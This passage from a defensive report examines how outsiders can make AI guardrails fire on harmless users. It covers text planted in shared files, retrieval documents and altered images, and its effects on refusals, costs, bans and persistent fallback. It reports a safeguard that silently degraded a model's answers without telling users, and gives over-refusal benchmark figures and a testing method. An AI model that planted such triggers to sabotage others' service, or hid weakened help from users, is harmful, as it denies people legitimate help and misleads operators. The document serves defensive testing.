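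The attacker can also run up the victim's bill. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity refusal that arrives before any output, but it does charge for one about biology. It says charging makes large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards harder, and that it charges only in categories with few false positives. But those false-positive rates are measured in ordinary use, and an attacker can cause false positives on purpose by planting text about biology where the victim's software will read it. The software's owner then pays for the refusals. One refusal costs little, but an agent that repeatedly sends a long history could waste a noticeable amount of money.

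### Match the response to the evidence

Bans, deletions and police reports do the most damage when a stranger has planted the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicion is correct, *B* the harm that acting on a correct suspicion prevents, and *C* the harm that acting on a false one causes. Acting does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In the invented package collection, suppose that missing a malicious package does 50 times as much harm as delaying a clean one. A package should then be held if its chance of being malicious is above 1/51, or about 2%. A refused package has a 17% chance, so it should be held. If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a justified one prevents, the threshold for banning the publisher is 50%, and 17% is far too low to justify a ban.

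However, an attacker can change *p*. After the flood of 2,000 harmless packages, a refused package has less than a 1% chance of being malicious, so the formula would release it. The attacker's own malware could then get through with the rest. The operator needs evidence that is harder to fake in bulk, such as what a program does when it runs.

KIberblick reports that under Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, a real-time block is not in itself a violation. That is the right approach to planted text, which can cause a block when the user has done nothing wrong. However, it also gives a real offender more attempts before losing the account.

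### Make actions visible and reversible

If a safeguard acts silently, the victim may not realise anything needs fixing. Anthropic built such a safeguard in June 2026. According to the documentation for its new model, Claude Fable 5, the company would weaken the model's answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

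According to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), Anthropic would alter the prompt or the model's internal workings rather than switch Fable to another model. Some coverage instead described the safeguard as a silent switch to a weaker model. Ready objected that a developer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was confused or a hidden rule had applied.

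An outsider could in principle have exploited the hidden safeguard by planting text about training AI models in a shared project, which might have made Claude's help worse for everyone working on it. The victims would have seen no refusal and had no log entry to search for. The 0.03% figure describes ordinary traffic, so it would not have reassured them.

Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised within a day or so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that flagged requests would visibly go to another model, Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

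Anthropic's documentation now lists categories of refusal, including cybersecurity, biology and the development of competing AI models, though some refusals fit no category. When a fallback model answers instead, the response includes that model's name. Anthropic also recommends recording each refusal and each fallback answer, and raising an alarm if the gap between the two counts grows. An operator who does this should notice a planted trigger much sooner than TomWikiAssist's operator, who took twelve hours.

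Attackers can still exploit visible fallback. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. One planted passage could therefore keep a conversation on a less capable model, though it wouldn't affect the customer's other conversations.

Openness also has drawbacks. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it. The company had been able to target the hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives. It told Goldman that users might now see more false positives. A safeguard that names the category it detected also helps attackers by showing them which subject their trial text triggered.

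Making a safeguard's actions reversible is a less expensive option. Antivirus software can quarantine a file instead of deleting it. Similarly, a platform that suspends an account can keep its contents until an appeal is over, though this takes storage and staff.

### Do not rely on one model

In the invented example, the collection could send the 119 refused packages to a second model before a person looks at them. If that model has the same refusal rates and its refusals are independent of the first model's, it would refuse about four of the 20 malicious packages and one of the 99 clean ones. A person would then examine about five packages instead of 119. If the two models share a guardrail, the second may refuse all 119.

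An independent second check is hard to get, because text that makes one model refuse often makes others refuse too, as TabooRAG's documents did. Claude's guardrails blocked JFrog's file in every setup, so falling back from one Claude model to another may not be enough, even though Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model separately. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as the simple rules that would have caught JFrog's file, is safer.

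If both models examine all 10,000 packages and the collection blocks any package that either refuses, the number of clean packages blocked by accident roughly doubles, from 99 to 197, and an attacker needs to trigger only the more sensitive model. Using the second model only after the first refuses avoids these problems and takes less compute, but it won't catch malware that the first model has wrongly classified as clean.

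### Does this let more harm through?

The main objection to these rules is that a safeguard that outsiders can't easily trigger may also miss more real harm. If an attacker gives harmless text the same features as harmful text, a guardrail can let both through or block both. Both defences that Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested made it harder to force refusals but let most harmful requests through.

The objection is strongest where a single miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could help someone develop a biological weapon. The classifier's safety margin meant that it also blocked questions that were very likely harmless. Such a margin gives an attacker more harmless subjects to use as triggers.

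In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. Better training can therefore reduce false positives without an equal loss of protection. But the 85% figure comes from people asking ordinary questions. Virology still triggers a fallback, so an attacker can still cause one by planting a passage on the subject.

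Several of the rules avoid the trade-off because they leave the safeguard as sensitive as before and change only what happens next. Recording a refusal as an unfinished check lets less harm through than counting it as a pass. Quarantining a dangerous file stops it as effectively as deleting it. Limiting each account's share of the review queue and adding a second check that doesn't use a language model don't loosen the safeguard either. Operators have little reason to delay these measures, apart from the expense.

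The other rules do have drawbacks. Partial answers can contain dangerous information, and a safeguard that is more lenient with outside text may miss a harmful request hidden in it. Approved access helps anyone who steals an approved account. A time limit lets unchecked actions through if the system fails open, and requiring stronger evidence for bans leaves some offenders active for longer. Telling users why a safeguard fired helps people trying to get past it.

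How readily a developer should accept refusals triggered by outsiders depends on the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. For help with biological weapons, a developer can reasonably keep a broad block and accept that outsiders will sometimes trigger it against a user, provided the user loses only one answer and not their account. A company that scans software has less reason to accept such refusals, because it can examine the file in other ways before anyone installs it.

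## How can a safeguard be tested for this?

A developer who accepts that outsiders will sometimes trigger a safeguard should find out how often they could do it and who would suffer. The usual tests for needless refusals measure neither, because they use harmless prompts that no attacker has altered.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe questions, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, and GPT-4 refused 6.4%.

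Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing of new ones for *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones that still looked risky. Three other models then voted on which were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

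The panel sometimes passed harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% would be harmful after it. That share could be higher in the hard set, since a prompt that several models refuse is more likely to be harmful. Refusing none of the prompts is therefore not necessarily ideal.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran both benchmarks and FalseReject in August 2026. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model itself refused.

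| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

These models now score almost the same on XSTest. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, which is consistent with the table. But Anthropic's guardrail blocked a further 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, so a user would have been refused on 23.6% of them.

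None of these scores measures what an attacker could do. Every model gets the same prompts, all of them questions from a user, whereas a real attack may put the trigger in a file or web page the user has never read. OR-Bench's hard set comes closest because it consists of prompts that models had refused, but they weren't designed to trigger the particular system under test.

The four image guardrails that Shi and colleagues attacked flagged at most 0.4% of harmless requests with unaltered pictures, but 70% to 86% with altered ones. The first figure is low partly because the researchers replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm when paired with an unaltered picture. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking that figure as evidence that guardrails rarely block harmless requests.

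### Measures

The adversarial false-positive rate is the most important measure. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a version of it for network monitoring, in which the attacker may alter harmless data only up to a fixed distance. If *A* is the set of alterations the attacker can make, the rate for the most effective one is

*F* = max over *a* in *A* of P(*f*(*a*(*x*)) = 1)

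where *x* is a randomly chosen harmless input and *f* = 1 means that the safeguard fires. Distance works well for pictures but less well for text, where one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so a person should check that the altered input is still harmless. Testers can't try every alteration, and a cleverer attacker may find a better one. The highest rate they find is therefore only a lower estimate of *F*.

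The rise in refusals caused by a trigger is

*Δ* = refusal rate with the trigger − refusal rate without it

on the same harmless prompts. Li and colleagues used a third version of each prompt, with a neutral word of similar length in place of the trigger. Suppose that a model refuses 4 of 200 prompts as written, 6 with a neutral word and 50 with the trigger. The rise is 25% − 2% = 23 percentage points, and about one point of it comes from adding any word at all.

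For a RAG system, blocking success follows the definition in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*:

*B* = questions with retrieval and refusal / questions answered before the attack

It also helps to report retrieval separately. On Natural Questions, the retriever selected 94% of MutedRAG's documents, but GPT-5.2 refused only 5.6% of the questions. A low *B* in that case depends on the model, so the operator should test again before switching models. Testers should also count empty answers like those Zhang and colleagues provoked in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*.

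Cost amplification measures how much extra work planted text causes:

*C* = cost of the check with planted text / cost with harmless text of the same length

The pages being compared should be the same length, because a guardrail may take longer on any long page. Zhou and colleagues also count an attack as successful if it pushes the guardrail past the operator's limit on time or length. The ratio of slowed time to normal time can mislead on its own. With a 30-second limit, a guardrail that slows from 0.1 seconds to 2 stays within it despite a ratio of 20, while one that slows from 10 seconds to 60 exceeds it with a ratio of only 6.

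A watermark detector can be tested by measuring the share of attempted forgeries it accepts. When the forger rewrites someone's text, a forgery should count only if it keeps the original meaning, as in *RLSpoofer* by Huang and colleagues.

Recovery time runs from when the trigger first works until normal service returns. It includes noticing the problem, finding the trigger, removing it and undoing the damage. Each step is worth timing separately, since restarting the agent faster would hardly have helped TomWikiAssist's operator, who first had to find the cause.

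### A test in seven steps

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. A guardrail checks what the assistant reads, and a customer's account is suspended after three blocks in a day.

1. List every action the safeguard can take, including any that follow automatically. Here it can block a reply and, indirectly, suspend an account.
2. For each action, list who can write the material that causes it. Customers write the emails, but they also forward messages from strangers, and the assistant looks up public product reviews.
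3. Decide what the attacker knows and can do.
4. Plant trigger material in a copy of the system, in each place the attacker could reach.
5. Measure what happens to other people's accounts and requests.
6. Clean up as the operator would in a real incident, and time the recovery.
7. Repeat the test after each update to the model, the guardrail or the software around them.

The first two steps can expose a serious flaw before anyone runs an experiment. In this shop, a stranger may be able to write a product review that gets a customer suspended for asking about the product three times.

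#### The attacker's access

Whether a safeguard passes a test can depend on how much access the attacker is assumed to have. When Shi and colleagues tried their images on guardrails the images weren't made for, at most 3.7% of the attacks worked. TabooRAG's documents, however, worked well on models they weren't made for, so keeping a guardrail private may not make it safe. Testers should therefore try several kinds of attack at each level of access: an outsider who can only plant text, one who can also query the system, and one who has a copy of the guardrail.

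Testers should also measure how often a trigger causes false alarms on requests they didn't use to develop it. Altered pictures caused Llama Guard 3 Vision to raise a false alarm 98.9% of the time with the prompts used to develop them, but 82.8% of the time with new prompts.

#### A realistic copy

The copy needs the same processing as the live system. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, compressing the altered pictures reduced false alarms from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced the rate to 61.4%. A copy without these steps would make the attack look stronger than it is. Testers would also underestimate the attack if the copy didn't store conversations, because they would see one refused reply and miss the lasting outage.

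The copy should be unable to suspend real accounts, send real reports or act on outside websites. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test that could reach a live website.

#### Recording refusals

A test log should record which component acted. Across all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's collection, including harmful ones, the guardrail issued about half of Opus 5's refusals before the model could answer. The log should also record when a blocked request goes to a fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one index of AI performance. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Scores that include fallback answers are closer to what users experience, while scores that count refusals as failures show more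 clearly how often the safeguard fires.

Counting replies that open like a refusal is easy but unreliable. In Jordan's tests, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two AI judges read the replies, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. The method undercounted refusals for Opus 5, giving 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because the model refused in a conversational tone. The judges disagreed with a human reader on 8 of 89 replies, and in 7 of those 8 they reported a refusal where the reader saw an answer.

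#### Recovery

One successful answer doesn't prove that the system has recovered, because the refusal may remain in the conversation and affect what the model does next. Jordan had nine models refuse one request and then asked them an unrelated question. Five were 12 to 31 percentage points less likely to answer than if they had received only the question. Opus 5 became more likely to answer. Jordan asked for negative opinions about institutions, which these models often decline to give, so the effect on ordinary requests is probably smaller. Testers should still continue the affected conversations for several turns and compare them with fresh ones.

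#### Updates

An update that strengthens a safeguard can also make it easier to trigger. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes retraining a detector on malicious pop-ups that had been getting past it. The attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But when the researchers replaced the malicious text with legitimate notices, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one type of agent and 76.7% with another, so a stranger might be able to stop the agent with such a notice.

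A safeguard's overall false-positive rate may not reveal a problem confined to one topic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One experiment simulated a single-topic attack on a model update. The overall false-positive rate stayed within 1.5 times that of a clean update in all 30 cases, so checking that rate wouldn't have caught the attack. Test prompts can catch it, but only if they cover the targeted topic and are kept secret from the attacker, so they can't come from public benchmarks.

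A new model may come with a differently tuned safeguard. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards fire on fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to fire than Opus 5's. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a result for one model holds for the next. After any change meant to reduce false positives, they should also rerun the harmful prompts, in case the safeguard now misses them.

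### What zero failures can prove

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a safeguard has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. *BACGUARD* (2026), which tests a guardrail that stops people from reaching data they aren't allowed to see, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests. It gives an upper limit of 0.22% for the rate of wrongful blocks, slightly more cautious than the 0.17% from the same calculation. The requests came from a program that imitated ordinary users, so the limit applies only to similar traffic, not to requests that an attacker has altered.

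The trials must also be independent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* used 20 harmless pages and ran each three times, making 60 runs for each combination of defence and agent. Several detectors raised no false alarms. If all 60 runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 5%. But if a detector always reacts the same way to the same page, there are only 20 independent trials, and the limit is about 14%. Testing more pages would have been more informative than repeating the same ones.

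The bigger limitation is that an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If each new trigger has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, by the same arithmetic that made 300 clean trials look reassuring. If that trigger works reliably, the attacker can then use it every time.

An average success rate hides how well the best trigger works. If testers try 30 triggers and one always gets the user blocked while the others never do, the average is 3.3%, but an attacker who uses only that trigger succeeds 100% of the time. Testers should retest the best trigger on new prompts, because it may have done well partly by luck, and then report its result.

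Statistics can therefore put an upper bound on the risk from a particular trigger or a defined kind of traffic, but not from every trigger somebody might invent. Restricting what the safeguard can do gives better assurance. If the guardrail in the hypothetical shop can't suspend accounts, no review can make it do so, and testers need only confirm that the restriction works.

### Test triggers that outsiders cannot use

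Developers still need to test how their software handles a refusal, without the risks of Anthropic's public string. A safer trigger would work only for a test account, require proof that the developer created it, and expire quickly.

The safest option is a simulated refusal, because it gives strangers no trigger to copy. The developer saves a real refusal from the AI service, removes any private data, and feeds the saved copy to the software instead of contacting the model. However, the copy can become outdated if the service changes its format.

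To allow tests of the live service, the AI company could offer a setting in the request, separate from the text that the model reads. Only someone logged in to a test account could switch it on. The contents of a web page or support ticket couldn't switch it on, because they go into the text.

However, this setting can't test whether the software finds and removes a harmful document from a stored conversation. That requires a trigger in the text, which the company could make safe as follows:

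1. The developer logs in to a test account and asks for a test code.
2. The company combines the account number, an expiry time ten minutes away and a random number, and adds an authentication code computed with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can make a valid code or change its details.
3. The developer puts the test code in a document and runs the test.
4. The service forces a refusal only if the authentication code is correct, the time hasn't run out and the request comes from the named account.

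The code should work more than once before it expires, so the developer can see whether the software keeps sending the poisoned history. If someone copies the code to a Wikipedia talk page, other people's assistants will treat it as ordinary text. So will the developer's own live service, if it uses a different account. Mixing up test and live accounts would undo this protection, so the company could limit test accounts to a small number of requests, making them impractical for running a real service.

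### Using published frameworks

Many organisations choose their security tests from published frameworks and guidance, such as MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and material from the software security group OWASP, the American standards agency NIST and the UK AI Security Institute. A heading such as "denial of service" or "false positives" doesn't prove that a framework covers this problem, because a tester could satisfy the first by flooding a server with traffic and the second by running XSTest.

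Under a suitable requirement, testers would try to trigger the safeguard with harmless material, using only the access an outsider could get. They would also record the effects on other users and how long recovery takes. If an organisation's framework doesn't include such a requirement, the organisation can add the seven steps to its own test plan.
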